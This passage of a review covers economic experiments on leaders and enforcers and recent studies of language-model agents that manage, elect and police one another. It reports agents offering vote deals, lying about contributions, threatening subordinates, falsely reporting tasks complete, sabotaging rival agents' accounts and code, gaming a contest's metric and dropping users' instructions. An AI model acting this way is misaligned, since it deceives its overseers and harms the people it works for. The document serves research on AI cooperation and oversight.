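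In the basic version, all four students chose at the same time. In the "boss" version, three chose first and the fourth saw their total before deciding what to give. In the "king" version, the fourth also moved last but could take any or all of what the others had put in. Each version also had a second form, in which the group started with a common pool of $120 and players decided how much to withdraw. The possible payoffs were the same in both forms.

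Average group earnings fell with a boss and fell further with a king. When the students started with private money, bosses added an average of $10.62 to the fund, measured after tripling, while kings took out $0.63. The other three students gave about the same under a boss as under a king. There is less evidence on bosses, since it comes from 15 groups. In the common-pool form, a boss made no detectable difference to the amount left in the pool.

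Kings behaved far worse when the money started in a common pool. The other three students together left about $40 that they could have withdrawn, and the average king took $18.16 of it on top of his own full allowance. These averages imply group earnings of about $55, much closer to the minimum than to the maximum. Cox and colleagues explain the difference by reciprocity, since a king has more of a favour to return when others have given away their own money than when they have taken from the pool, even if they took less than the limit.

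The king held only one of the five powers, moving the reward, but nothing checked his use of it. The others could not leave or replace him, and because there was only one round, he had no future cooperation to lose. In Ferreira and Li's economic model, the subordinate's threat to leave keeps a permanent manager working.

### Choosing to live under sanctions

Gürerk, Irlenbusch and Rockenbach gave people that freedom to leave in a 2006 experiment with 84 participants in groups of 12. In each of 30 rounds, participants chose between a community with sanctions and one without. Each participant received 20 tokens to keep or contribute to their community's fund, which was multiplied by 1.6 and split equally among its members. Members of the sanctioning community could then spend tokens to change one another's earnings, and each token spent either raised another member's earnings by one token or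 cut them by three.

Most participants avoided the sanctioning community at first, but 92.9% chose it in the final round. Its members then contributed 19.3 of their 20 tokens on average, compared with 3.2 in the other community, and earned 51.4 tokens compared with 41.9. *The competitive advantage of sanctioning institutions revisited* (Lo Iacono, Przepiorka and colleagues, 2023) repeated the experiment between 2019 and 2021 with 1,008 people in seven European laboratories. Five met all the replication criteria. In Oxford only 64% chose sanctions in the final round, and in both Oxford and Warsaw the sanctioning community's earnings advantage was too small to be reliable.

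This success came under conditions that differ from those in Ferreira and Li's model, which implies that a group can't give everyone the power to punish because each will retaliate. The software shuffled the display in every round, so participants could not track one another and had trouble identifying a target for revenge. They also spent tokens on punishment that brought them no direct return, which the self-interested players in the model would not do.

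#### Paying for an automatic enforcer

*Self-Organization for Collective Action* (Markussen, Putterman and Tyran, 2011) tested whether people would rather punish one another or pay for a central enforcer. The experiment involved 260 people in Copenhagen, in groups of five. Each person received 20 points a round, and every point contributed to the fund returned 0.4 to each member, so a player gained 0.6 by keeping a point instead of contributing it.

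Groups could adopt a formal scheme that fined members for each point they kept and charged everyone a fixed fee per round. The fine was either 0.4 or 0.8, and only the higher fine was enough to deter a selfish player. The fee was either 2 or 8. Under the informal alternative, members could spend one point to take four from somebody else. The groups voted six times, each time between two of three options: formal sanctions, informal sanctions or no sanctions.

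In the first vote, about 80% of groups rejected informal sanctions, in which members punish one another. When groups faced the same choice in the fourth vote, between half and two-thirds accepted them, depending on the treatment. In the last vote, groups chose between informal and formal sanctions. When the formal scheme had the 0.8 fine and the low fee, 57% of groups chose it. In the other three treatments, most groups chose informal sanctions.

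Standard theory predicts that groups will accept the 0.8 fine even at the higher fee. Selfish players would contribute nothing without sanctions and earn 20 points each, but with the fine they would contribute everything and keep 32 after the fee. In practice, people without sanctions typically contributed about 11 points and earned about 31. Under the 0.8 fine, people contributed about 19 and earned roughly 39 before the fee and 31 after it, so the fee almost exactly offset the gain from enforcement.

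Results from another 75 participants, who played under schemes that the experimenters imposed, suggest that informal sanctions and the weaker fine worked better when the group had chosen them by vote. Markussen and colleagues (2014) report in the published version that their results held under several changes to the design. In a parallel experiment, *State or Nature?* (Kamei, Putterman and Tyran, 2014), groups set the terms of the formal scheme themselves. These schemes were popular and efficient when they had no up-front cost.

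The formal enforcer in Copenhagen was a computer program that tracked every contribution and could not be bribed. The votes therefore show what people would pay for reliable enforcement, but not whether they would trust an enforcer that could make mistakes or cheat.

#### Human enforcers, elected and otherwise

Letting only one person punish protects cooperators. When everyone can punish, some people punish those who contribute most. Fischer, Grechenig and Meier (2016), in *Monopolizing Sanctioning Power under Noise Eliminates Perverse Punishment*, found that a single punisher ended this but did not increase cooperation. Nicklisch, Grechenig and Thöni (2015), in *Information-sensitive Leviathans*, let players move between institutions and found that the success of central punishment depended heavily on how well people could observe one another's contributions.

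How the enforcer is chosen also affects cooperation. Grossman and Baldassarri combined experimental games with observational data on 1,541 Ugandan farmers from 50 communities. Farmers contributed more when a central authority within the community could punish them, and those who elected that authority contributed more than those who got one by lottery. *Strike one hundred to educate one*, a study of collective punishment, cites similar evidence from other research that punishment by peers generally worked better than punishment by a central authority, but that an elected authority did better than peers.

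People can also create a central enforcer without an election. In *Building the Leviathan* (Gross, Méder and colleagues, 2016), group members could give someone else their power to punish. Cooperative members who did not want to punish voluntarily gave their power to members who did, so power became concentrated. These groups sustained cooperation where ordinary peer punishment failed.

### Enforcers who can take bribes

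All of these enforcers could be lazy or unfair, but nobody could bribe them. *Corruption, Cooperation, and the Evolution of Prosocial Institutions* (Muthukrishna, 2018) describes an experiment, published by Muthukrishna and three colleagues in 2017, that tested the effect of bribes. According to LSE, the London university where he works, 194 people took part. They played a game in which a leader could punish members for failing to contribute to a shared fund. In the bribery version, members could also send money to the leader, who could accept it instead of punishing them.

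Contributions to the fund fell by 25% on average. Giving the leader more power to punish increases cooperation in the ordinary game, but it reduced contributions in the game with bribery.

For example, suppose ten people, including the leader, each have $10, and contributions to the fund are tripled and split equally among all ten. A member who contributes $10 gets $3 back, losing $7, while the leader gains $3. Any bribe between $3 and $7 therefore leaves both of them better off than an honest contribution would, but the other eight people each miss out on $3. The member won't pay a bribe larger than the punishment, so a leader who can impose a $2 penalty can collect at most $2, and one who can impose a $10 penalty can collect almost $7.

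Transparency, which let members see more of what was happening, raised contributions if the fund multiplied money generously or the leader had strong powers, though not to the level reached without bribery. If the fund multiplied money only a little and the leader was weak, transparency had no effect or made matters worse. Muthukrishna attributes this to people learning both that everyone pays bribes and how much they pay. A shared record of an enforcer's dealings could have the same effect if nobody can act on it.

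The way enforcers are paid can also corrupt them, even without bribes. A review, *Punishment*, cites an experiment in Liberia by Beekman and colleagues in which leaders' punishments promoted cooperation only when the leaders received a flat fee, not when they profited from each punishment. Alchian and Demsetz would pay the monitor whatever remains after the team members are paid, but the Liberian result suggests that a flat fee may be safer when the enforcer's income would otherwise come from penalties.

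### How much carries over to AI agents

The results on kings and bribes are the most likely to carry over to AI agents, because they depend mainly on what each participant can gain. If anything, experiments with people may understate the problem. The average king took less than half of what the others had left in the common pool, while an agent that only maximised its own reward would take all of it. If the other agents expected this, they would leave nothing for it to take.

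The successes of self-government are less secure because they relied on people who cooperated without being forced and gave up some of their own earnings to punish others. In the Copenhagen game, purely selfish agents would earn 20 without sanctions instead of 31, so the expensive enforcer that most groups rejected would leave them better off, though they might still fail to adopt it. In *The Hard Problem of Cooperation*, Eriksson and Strimling (2012) sorted people into cooperative and uncooperative groups by how they had played earlier. Strong sanctions produced high contributions in both kinds of group when the experimenters imposed them, but uncooperative groups that had to develop the institution by voting did not solve their problem.

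The benefit of elections may not carry over to AI agents either. Farmers may have contributed more under elected leaders because they felt bound to someone they had chosen, or because voters picked better enforcers. Agents that respond only to reward could benefit from better enforcers but would have no reason to feel bound by an election. Language models learn from human writing and may reproduce some human attitudes to authority, so their behaviour has to be tested directly.

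Democratic AI offers some evidence on whether a rule developed with one kind of player works with another. With equal endowments, the rule trained on simulated selfish players did about as well with real people as the rule trained on imitations of people, which received 47.9% of the vote. The selfish model failed when endowments were unequal and the head player's reaction mattered more. The experiment tested transfer only from simulated players to people, so a rule that people like could still fail among AI agents.

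Voting would also work differently among AI agents. Koster and colleagues used exclusion lists to stop people from taking part twice, though they could not be certain this always worked. Copying an AI agent is much easier than recruiting another person. If each agent had one vote, a company with one agent in a group of four could add three copies and hold four of the seven votes. Giving each owner one vote would prevent this, but somebody would have to verify who owned each agent.

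## Experiments with language models that manage other agents

In most experiments with language-model agents, researchers don't train the agents on the game. They describe the rules in a prompt, usually tell each agent to earn as much as it can, and otherwise rely on what the model has already learned. Such agents may keep promises that reduce their reward, or follow a manager that never punishes anyone. Since 2025, several teams have had such agents manage one another, and some have let them elect their managers or write their own rules.

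### What a manager adds

*The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (Seyedin, Yun and colleagues, 2026) tested managers in the Hierarchical Game, which five agents play for 20 rounds. In each round, every agent receives 20 tokens and chooses how many to put into a shared pool. The game multiplies the pool by 1.6 and splits it equally, so an agent gets back 0.32 tokens for each one it contributes. One agent, the manager, sees what each agent gave, while the workers see only the total. The manager can spend up to 10 tokens on punishment and up to 10 on rewards. Each token it spends takes 3 tokens from the agent it punishes or gives 3 to the agent it rewards.

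A worker that keeps all its tokens instead of contributing them gains 13.6. The whole punishment budget removes 30, enough to cancel that gain for only two of the four workers. The manager also pays for punishments and rewards out of its own earnings, so a manager that cared only about the current round would spend nothing on them.

The team tested six models, usually with the same model behind all five agents. The most striking result was for Grok 3, whose agents contributed in 16% of cases without a manager and 100% with one. Seyedin and colleagues attribute the increase to the manager's power to punish. But only the agents with a manager could send messages, so another of the team's experiments is needed to separate the effects of punishment and messaging. The table shows how often agents contributed any amount, the paper's measure of cooperation.

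| Condition | Grok | Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| No messages, no manager (first experiment) | 16% | 0% |
| No messages, no manager (second experiment) | 4.5% | 0% |
| Messages, no manager | 95% | 62% |
| Messages and a manager | 100% | 56–76% |

Grok's agents gave an average of 19 of their 20 tokens when they could send messages but had no manager, so most of Grok's rise came from being able to talk.

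The first two rows describe the same set-up, and other models' results varied far more between the two experiments. Gemini agents cooperated 96% of the time in one and 55.5% in the other, while DeepSeek agents went from 64% to 97%. The paper gives five runs per set-up in its main text and two to five in an appendix. It reports averages without a measure of variance, so small differences between its conditions are weak evidence.

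This affects the paper's ranking of managers, which puts a fixed manager first, an elected one second and a rotating one last. When they are ranked by earnings, the elected and rotating managers swap places. Averaged over the six models, agents gained about 302 tokens under a fixed manager, 299 under a rotating one and 295 under an elected one. The fixed manager's first place agrees with Ferreira and Li's case for permanent managers, but their argument depends on subordinates being free to leave, and no agent here could.

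The manager made a clearer difference in groups that mixed five models. With an elected manager, all six mixes cooperated at least 99% of the time. Without one, cooperation fell by 9 to 19.5 percentage points in the five mixes that included Qwen and barely changed in the one that didn't.

The team also placed a manager running one model over four workers running another. Qwen workers cooperated between 91% and 95% of the time whether Claude, Grok or GPT-4o managed them. Claude workers cooperated fully even under a Qwen manager, but gave only 10 tokens each, compared with almost 20 under Grok. The team reported no punishments or rewards in any of the six pairings, so the workers must have responded to the manager's messages, to one another or to the possibility of punishment.

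A leader can help a group without any control over rewards. *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership* (Faulkner, Deshpande and colleagues, 2026) tested this with AgentElect, a simulation in which agents share a stock of fish for up to six cycles. The leader sees what everyone caught, reports on it and proposes a plan, but each agent decides how much to catch. Across all the models tested, groups with elected leaders caught 55.4% more in total than groups without leaders, and their stock lasted more than twice as long.

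Appointing a leader doesn't always help. In Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), groups of agents spent 12 hours building a computer game. Some groups had a "CEO" agent that assigned the work, and others organised themselves. Prompting for one structure or the other made little difference, and all the games were bad.

### How managers use the position

In the basic Hierarchical Game, the manager receives no salary. When the researchers paid it 5 tokens a round, more models began offering private deals for votes. In a separate experiment, they made punishment anonymous, so an agent lost tokens without learning who had taken them or why, and the other agents didn't see the punishment. The table shows deal offers per 100 agent-rounds (an agent-round is one agent playing one round) and the share of agents' public statements about their contributions that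 were false.

| Model | Deals, unpaid manager | Deals, paid manager | False statements, open punishment | False statements, anonymous punishment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 20.0 | 23.8 | 0% | 2.0% |
| Qwen | 12.0 | 26.0 | 21.4% | 21.7% |
| Gemini | 0 | 7.2 | 4.2% | 7.3% |
| DeepSeek | 0 | 4.2 | 0% | 0% |
| Grok | 0 | 1.4 | 0% | 4.3% |
| GPT-4o | 0 | 0 | 0% | 2.4% |

When the post paid its holder, three more models joined in the deal-making and Qwen made more than twice as many offers. Deal-making fell when the holder instead lost 3 tokens a round. The agents kept only 18% of the deals that the team could trace from vote to reward. Not every deal was corrupt, since one message in this category was an ordinary campaign promise, in which a Claude agent asked for a vote and said it would reward cooperators if elected. Nobody has yet checked the categories against human judgement.

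Dishonesty rose only slightly under anonymous punishment, by at most about four percentage points. A statement counted as false if it differed from the agent's real contribution by more than 5 tokens or by a quarter of the stated amount. The paper's description of this experiment lists only four models and omits Gemini and DeepSeek, so the figures for those two need particular caution. The agents could also have guessed who was punishing them, since only the manager had that power. Secret penalties also prevent voters from telling whether the manager is using its budget fairly, a problem the figures do not measure.

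Managers can also mislead the people above them. *Coercion and deception in AI to AI management*, a study on the Effective Altruism Forum, put models in charge of a subordinate agent. Every model except Anthropic's escalated to threats, and Grok and Gemini also falsely reported that the task was complete. Anthropic's models did neither. The other developers' models were highly coercive when the prompt described the other agent as a subordinate instead of a peer, but this wording also made models more likely to suspect they were being tested.

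#### A ruler that can take the pool

None of these managers could keep what they took from others. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (Borah, 2026) removes that limit in a simulation called SovSim, which adapts the human experiment on bosses and kings. The dominant agents in SovSim extract resources for themselves but do not set other agents' rewards.

Four copies of a model share a pool of $120 for up to 12 rounds. Each can take up to $30 a round. The remainder then doubles, up to a maximum of $120, so the pool refills completely if the agents take no more than $60 in total that round. If less than $12 remains, the pool collapses and the game ends. The payoffs in each round match the human experiment, so an agent that maximizes only its payoff in the current round takes as much as it can.

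The table gives results for the six models in the main comparison, with five runs per model in each game. The last column shows the percentage fall in survival, calculated for each model and then averaged across models.

| Game | Dominant agent's advantage | Runs in which the pool lasted 12 rounds | Average fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal agents | None | 90% | – |
| Boss | Moves last and sees what the others took | 47% | 53% |
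| King | Moves last and can take everything that is left | 23% | 77% |
| King who announces the pool | Also tells the others how much the pool holds, truthfully or not | 13% | 87% |

Across all eleven models that Borah tested, the falls were 35%, 73% and 87%.

With GPT-5, a cap on how much the leader could take made a large difference. The pool survived every run with a boss, who could take no more than the others, but didn't survive any run with a king. With GPT-4o, the pool survived every run with a king, who took an average of 30% of what the others had left. In one of those runs, the king took little until the final round, when it took a large share.

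The pools collapsed even when the model understood the rules. GPT-4o-mini answered every question correctly in a separate test on choosing a sustainable amount, but with a king its pool lasted only one round in every run. The agents could not communicate, punish the king or replace it, so SovSim is evidence about unchecked access to a shared pool. A planner would have similar access if it could keep the taxes it collected.

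### Whether voters can remove a manager

In the Hierarchical Game, the agents vote for a manager every five rounds. The current manager defends its record, all candidates make speeches, and the candidate with the most votes wins. Groups running a single model never replaced their manager in 27 elections. Groups that mixed models did so in 4 of 48, and each time the post passed between Claude and Grok.

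Seyedin and colleagues found that the challengers split the opposition vote. With five voters, an incumbent that votes for itself needs only one more vote to win if the other three agents each choose a different candidate. A run-off between the top two candidates would remove this advantage, but they did not test one.

The result is weaker evidence of entrenched power than it appears. When all the candidates are copies of one model, voters have little reason to think a challenger would manage better. The mixed groups were already cooperating almost perfectly. The voters never faced a manager that was clearly abusing its position, which is the case elections most need to handle. The 48 elections also came from few games, since a 20-round game has room for only about four elections.

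#### Voting for a tax planner

*LLM Economist* (Karten, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated economy in which managers changed much more often. As in the AI Economist, a planner taxes workers by income bracket and the simulator shares out the revenue equally, but language models replace the trained learners. Each of up to 100 workers has a skill level and a personal description, such as a teacher who favours public services or an entrepreneur who resents taxes. The workers choose how many hours to work.

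The planner's objective is the sum of the workers' utilities, each divided by that worker's income, so low earners count for more. Its prompt includes earlier tax schedules and their results, and it can move each rate by up to 20 percentage points at a time. Workers need time to adjust to new rates, so the planner reached 62% of the best possible welfare when it changed them every 8 steps, compared with 90% when it waited 128 steps.

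In the main test, with seven tax brackets, the planner's schedule produced 93% more welfare than the US federal income tax, while a schedule based on Saez's approach produced 114% more than the federal tax. The Saez-based schedule also did better than the planner's in a second test with three brackets and purely rational workers. Neither test supports the abstract's description of the planner as improving on Saez. However, the researchers found the Saez-based schedules by adjusting the planner's solution.

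A small model, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, found most of the available gain without using a tax formula. But the size of that gain depends on the simulated workers. In the main test, workers lost utility whenever the language model judged them dissatisfied with their taxes, so the planner could raise welfare partly by choosing rates that suited the workers' descriptions.

The researchers then let the workers elect a planner each tax year. Candidates published their reasoning and a tax schedule before the vote. In a run with three workers, two repeatedly elected each other. Both kept their utility at around 8,000, while the third worker's was about 25% lower. In a run with 100 workers, the planner changed almost every year. Welfare jumped when a new planner had an exceptionally good schedule and drifted when the schedule was poor.

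#### Why one office changed hands and the other did not

Voters decide different things in the two games. In the Hierarchical Game, everyone gains if everyone contributes, so the agents mostly want the same thing from a manager. In the other game, a tax schedule divides reward between workers with different incomes. Some workers would always do better under another schedule, and a challenger can try to build a majority from them.

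The challengers also had an easier task in the tax game. They offered voters exact rates to compare with the current ones, while candidates in the Hierarchical Game gave speeches about how they would manage. According to the paper, workers in the tax game vote either to keep the planner or to replace it with a challenger, so the opposition cannot split its vote. The workers' varied descriptions also gave them more reasons to disagree. These differences probably explain much of the contrast, but the two experiments also used different models, and neither team changed these features one at a time.

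A few agents can keep control even when the office changes hands often. In the three-worker economy, the office moved back and forth between two workers, and the same worker lost out throughout. Counting elections would make this permanent majority look like healthy competition. It would be better to check whether agents that are doing badly can ever gain from an election.

Candidates in AgentElect had personalities ranging from altruistic to competitive, and voters strongly preferred those who cared about the group. The table shows the average total catch for groups of eight GPT-4o agents prompted to be honest.

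| Leader | Total catch |
|---|---|
| Appointed, prosocial (values its own and the group's reward) | 221 |
| Appointed, altruistic | 182 |
| Elected | 179 |
| Appointed, individualistic | 165 |
| No leader | 118 |
| Appointed, competitive | 101 |

Averaged over all models and settings, elected leaders beat appointed ones by 16.7%. This comparison weights the four leader personalities equally, as if appointed leaders were chosen at random. Elections mainly protected the groups from a bad appointment. Based on the table, an appointer could match the elected groups by picking the prosocial leader about 41% of the time and otherwise choosing at random among the other three.

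That protection depended on which candidates ran and whether they told the truth. When the candidates skewed towards selfish personalities and the prompts allowed deception, the average catch in groups with elected leaders fell from 171 to 122, close to the catch of about 118 in leaderless groups under the same prompts.

### When agents write the rules themselves

An election changes who holds power but not the rules. In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, Rehm (2026) let the agents write the rules too. Ruan and Zhang's AgentCity would also let agents write the rules, but Rehm notes that AgentCity has no completed evaluation.

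Five agents share a fishery for 12 rounds, and each needs 7 units of fish a round to stay in the game. They can propose laws as short computer programs that set catch limits, impose fines, move savings or expel a member. The software tests each proposal on a copy of the game and shows voters a preview of its effects. A law that wins a majority runs automatically in every later round. The designer still controls what laws can change, and the software rejects any law that creates money.

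When fish were plentiful, self-government raised the share of groups that finished without anyone starving from 52.5% to 75%. This result is only suggestive because it isn't statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. In the harshest version, the sustainable catch fell to 28 units, enough for four agents but not five. Self-government made almost no difference there, raising the share from zero to 2.5%.

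Rehm tried several changes to the harshest version:

| Change | Groups that finished without starvation |
|---|---|
| Majority vote, no change | 2.5% |
| One agent can pass laws alone | 15% |
| Agents reason at greater length | 27.5% |
| The group starts with 100 units in a shared treasury | 27.5% |

Giving one agent all the lawmaking power helped less than giving the group some savings. The improvement under a single ruler could be due to chance. The ruler also passed slightly fewer laws than the majority had, so one that passed more laws might have done better.

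The groups often failed because they voted down laws that could have saved them. Agents frequently proposed to expel somebody, but when the preview named the victim, only 1.6% of these laws passed. Rehm then took one law from a game and asked agents to vote on different versions of it. When the law expelled a named agent immediately, 8% voted for it, compared with 55% when the expulsion would happen only in a later crisis and the preview showed no victim. Many voters understood what they were approving, since two-thirds mentioned the removal in their reasons. The gap in support remained when agents saw the full code.

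Whoever designs the ballot therefore has some control over which laws pass. In Rehm's game, the researcher's software determined the ballot's design. A system that asks agents to approve contracts would have the same problem if the proposer wrote the summary, because the proposer could make any harm to the other agents depend on a condition that had not yet been met.

#### Contracts, mediators and repeated play

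*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways for selfish language-model agents to cooperate, testing six models in four social dilemmas, including the Prisoner's Dilemma. In two of these arrangements, the agents help write the terms. In one, each agent drafts a contract. In the other, each drafts a plan for a mediator, a program that acts for any agent that delegates its decision. The agents vote on the drafts, and each then decides whether to accept the contract or, in the second arrangement, use the mediator.

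The other arrangements need no enforcer. In repeated play, the same agents meet again and can respond to what happened before. With reputation, agents meet new partners but can see those partners' past actions. The table shows the average payoff on a scale where 0 is the payoff if all agents defect and 1 is the payoff if all cooperate. The last column shows the result after simulated selection, in which the more successful models became more common.

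| Arrangement | Average payoff | After selection |
|---|---|---|
| No mechanism | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Reputation, including partners' past partners | 0.23 | not measured |
| Reputation, partner's own record only | 0.32 | not measured |
| Repeated play | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Mediator | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contract | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Contracts worked best at first, but repeated play worked almost as well once the weaker models had become rare. Capable agents that keep dealing with the same partners may therefore not need an enforcer, though the case for one is stronger when partners keep changing. Reputation worked poorly, and it worked even less well when agents had more information about the past. A shared record would provide such information, but these models did not use the information they had well enough to sustain cooperation.

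Some models also gained more from the contracts than the average shows. A version of Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning earned 1.14, more than its payoff from full cooperation, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 earned 0.56 and GPT-4o 0.45. Voting on the drafts did not prevent this unequal split. Tewolde and colleagues describe Claude as sometimes "overly nice" under contracts. No model averaged more than 0.87 with a mediator, which, unlike a contract, cannot move reward between agents.

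The software faithfully carried out every contract and every mediator's plan, whereas *Guardrails Between Agents* (Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin, 2026) tested a host that cheated.

#### A contest on the winner's terms

Agents can also create an incentive layer when nobody has given them one. Anthropic told three copies of the same Claude model to rewrite one program on a shared server, one in Rust, one in Go and one in TypeScript. The agents did not know about one another at first, and nobody was in charge. They soon assumed the others were deliberately obstructing them. They disabled one another's accounts, wrote scripts that repeatedly shut down competing programs, and disguised their own code as a rival's.

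Anthropic ran 120 episodes of up to four hours with each model. Most episodes with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 either ended with one agent forcing the others out or never reached a settlement. With Mythos 5, 98% of episodes ended in a truce, sometimes after one agent had locked out the others. Behaviour can therefore change a great deal between model generations, which is a reason for caution about all the results from older models.

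In several Mythos 5 episodes, the agents agreed to compare how well the three versions performed and let the winner keep the program. The Rust agent looked for measures that would seem neutral but probably favour Rust. In its private reasoning, it called the idea "self-serving but genuinely principled" and warned itself not to be seen as "metric shopping". Rust won, and the other agents accepted the result.

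The Rust agent had influenced what the contest measured, so it did not need to cheat. If the contest had tested how easily the users' staff could maintain the code, a different agent might have won.

Each losing agent also dropped its user's instruction to produce the program in a particular language. It did this to honour the agents' agreement to hold the contest, which the users had never seen or consented to.

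## Tests of central enforcers that cheat or fail

In most of the experiments so far, the researchers' own software applied the rules faithfully, regardless of who wrote them. Hyland-Wood and colleagues removed that guarantee in CoordX World, a simulated town where ten language-model agents work, talk and vote. The agents can also punch or intimidate one another, steal credits and burn buildings, all of which the researchers count as crimes. An agent can profit from crime because intimidating another agent raises its own Influence score, which sets its pay for work.

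### A host that cheats for its own side

The researchers split the agents among three organisations, with four in C and three each in A and B. In the central arrangement, C hosted the platform. Its software blocked crimes, kept the only log and used that log to judge every complaint. An agent that lost a case paid a penalty. In the alternative, all three organisations held a shared record and each checked it independently.

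Each arrangement ran five times with C honest and five times with C cheating, for two simulated days per run. The cheating was hard-coded rather than chosen by an agent. C let its own agents' crimes through and deleted them from its log. Every four hours, it also filed a false report of intimidation against a random agent from A or B, for a total of 55 over the five cheating runs.

| Arrangement | Crimes | Attempts refused | False reports upheld |
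|---|---|---|---|
| Central host, honest | 0 | 69 | none filed |
| Central host, cheating | 71 | 6 | 55 of 55 |
| Shared record, C honest | 0 | 88 | none filed |
| Shared record, C cheating | 0 | 129 | 0 of 55 |

Under the cheating host, agents filed 42 genuine complaints and C upheld none. The written rules did not change. C abused only its powers to judge and to move reward, so an inspector who read the rules would have found nothing wrong.

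Belonging to the host's organisation gave an agent little protection. One of C's agents, Anchor, committed all 71 crimes, 39 of them against other agents from C. Agents from C filed 15 of the 42 complaints, and the host rejected those too.

### How each organisation checks the record

Each action in the shared record is an entry with a cryptographic signature that proves who wrote it and a reference to the permission that allows the action. *CoordX Types* (Hyland-Wood, Ewin and Robinson, 2026) calls the rules for reading entries a "type". A record identifies its type by a digest, a fingerprint computed from the exact text of the rules. Changing a rule changes the digest, so nobody can alter the rules unnoticed.

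Suppose Anchor tries to punch an agent from A:

1. C submits the signed entry and declares it valid.
2. A and B each check the signature and the permission, then apply the type to the entry and to the earlier entries it depends on.
3. The calculation uses no clock or hidden data, so A and B reach the same verdict, which is that the type forbids punching.
4. The program that runs the town carries out an action only if every organisation except the actor's own accepts it. C's declaration therefore counts for nothing, and the punch never happens.

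C's software made such declarations for 79 attempted crimes, and A and B refused them all. The false reports failed because a conviction required a signed entry recording the crime. When C accused an agent from A, B found no such entry.

The protection came from these checks. In an earlier study in the same town, signing every action without checking it against any rule made no meaningful difference to crime.

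Even with a shared record, an agent can pay the same credits to two others at once. Both entries can be valid, because neither entry's history includes the other. A type can label the credits "spent twice", but it doesn't determine which payment counts. An incentive layer has to settle that, and blockchains do so by having participants agree on a single order of entries.

Signatures also reveal a forged entry but not a missing one. *From Conversations to Commitments* (2026) describes another shared-record design for agents, built on a network whose relays collect signed records from many servers. Whoever configures a relay chooses which records it collects, and so keeps some central control.

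### What the agents did about the host

The contrast in the table followed from the design, and the researchers treated it as a check that their software worked. They predicted that agents from A and B would respond by no longer filing useless complaints or by striking back at C.

The agents did neither. Agents from A and B suffered 11 crimes on the first day and 21 on the second, and their complaints rose from 3 to 24. They attempted 5 crimes against C's agents under the cheating host and 6 under the honest one. No agent proposed removing any of C's agents, although removing Anchor would probably have ended the crimes.

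Hyland-Wood and colleagues conclude that current agents cannot be relied on to notice or correct a dishonest host. However, the researchers told agents in the prompt for every condition that the platform refused crimes and that the record would prove any crime they reported. Both statements were false under the cheating host, and agents without this assurance might have become suspicious sooner. Agents also had only two days to react, and the researchers had appointed the host, unlike the elected managers in other experiments.

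Every agent ran on the same Grok model, which the researchers chose because an earlier Grok society had been especially violent. Anchor's profile included the instruction to "manufacture productive conflict". The 71 crimes are therefore weak evidence of how often an ordinary agent would exploit a corrupt host. The number of crimes also varied widely between runs, from 4 to 32. The researchers designed the shared-record system they were testing, although they registered their predictions in advance and published their code and every run.

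Nobody attacked the record system itself, because the agents had no means of attacking the protocol, the type or the program that ran the town. That program remained a central component that everyone had to trust. The shared record took away the host's power to permit crimes, but because an action needed the approval of every other organisation, any one of them could block all of the others' legitimate work. C never used this power to refuse a valid action by A or B.

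The study didn't test an intermediate arrangement, such as a central host that gave the others copies of its log, so it doesn't show whether a simpler safeguard would have been enough.

### Preventing defection and punishing it

CoordX World's rules prevented crimes by rejecting attempts to commit them. In an earlier study there, the researchers allowed crimes but let victims and witnesses report them to an honest judge. The signed record proved 92% of reports, while witness testimony proved 42%. Punishment didn't stop Anchor, which received almost all the penalties. The median time from a penalty to the same agent's next crime was one simulated hour.

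The researchers roughly estimated that crime was still profitable. An agent gained 80 Influence from intimidation and lost 210 if a report was proven, but agents reported only about a third of crimes, so the expected loss was about 69 even with certain proof. To make intimidation unprofitable, agents would have had to report more than 38% of cases with the signed record, or more than 78% with witnesses, when a report of intimidation had a 48.6% chance of success.

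*Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (Ng and Shen, 2026) compares more ways of preventing and punishing defection. In its simulated market, 18 agents running on DeepSeek-V3 each produce one of three goods and need the other two. An agent can defect by taking a partner's goods and delivering nothing. The researchers added 16 saboteurs over 200 rounds. The table shows the average total reward of the honest agents.

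| Mechanism | How it works | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Mediator | Carries out trades for agents that delegate them | 1,556 |
| Changing partners | Agents cut links with defectors and seek new partners | 1,352 |
| Regulator | Fines or suspends agents that defect often or trade too little | 1,288 |
| None | Agents can only talk | 1,209 |
| Contracts | An agent that breaks signed terms pays its partner 6 | 1,130 |
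| Reputation | Everyone sees a trust score for each agent | 1,105 |
| Court | Judges complaints for a fee | 852 |
| Peer sanctions | An agent spends 1 to take 3 from another | 685 |

When both parties delegate a trade to the mediator, neither can defect. The service is free, and the agents vote on its rules at the start. Contracts, which worked best in the experiments by Tewolde and colleagues, did worse here than having no mechanism. Agents breached 21% of the contracts that came due, and the extra steps reduced trade.

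The court's own fees made it less effective. Filing a complaint costs 1, winning brings 3, and an invalid complaint costs another 2. A victim therefore gains on average by filing only if the chance of winning is above 60%. If the court cheated as C did and treated every complaint as invalid, each complaint would cost the victim 3.

These results come from a single run of each mechanism. Ng and Shen also tested the mediator against saboteurs driven by language models, and their strongest attack cut honest agents' reward by 13.3%. A cruder attack coincided with a 14% increase, so differences of this size are weak evidence. The mediator's 29% lead over no mechanism is more convincing but also needs repeating.

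The saboteurs attacked only the traders, not the mediator, which the simulation's software ran honestly. The mediator handled 57.8% of trades, so a dishonest one could have done a lot of harm. The court needed less trust because it could act only after a complaint. Agents could also stop delegating to a mediator they distrusted, but they would first have to notice the cheating, and the agents in CoordX World showed little sign of noticing it.

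#### A regulator with published rules

The market's regulator is adapted from one that *Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) proposed to counter collusion. In that paper's experiment, two companies' agents decide how much of each of two products to make. The agents can reduce competition by each specialising in one product.

The regulator publishes its whole rulebook before trading starts. One program looks for signs of collusion in public market data, and another applies the listed penalties. The penalties start with a warning and rise to fines of 35% to 100% of a round's profit, then to suspension. A log that nobody can edit records every step, so an auditor can check each penalty against the rulebook.

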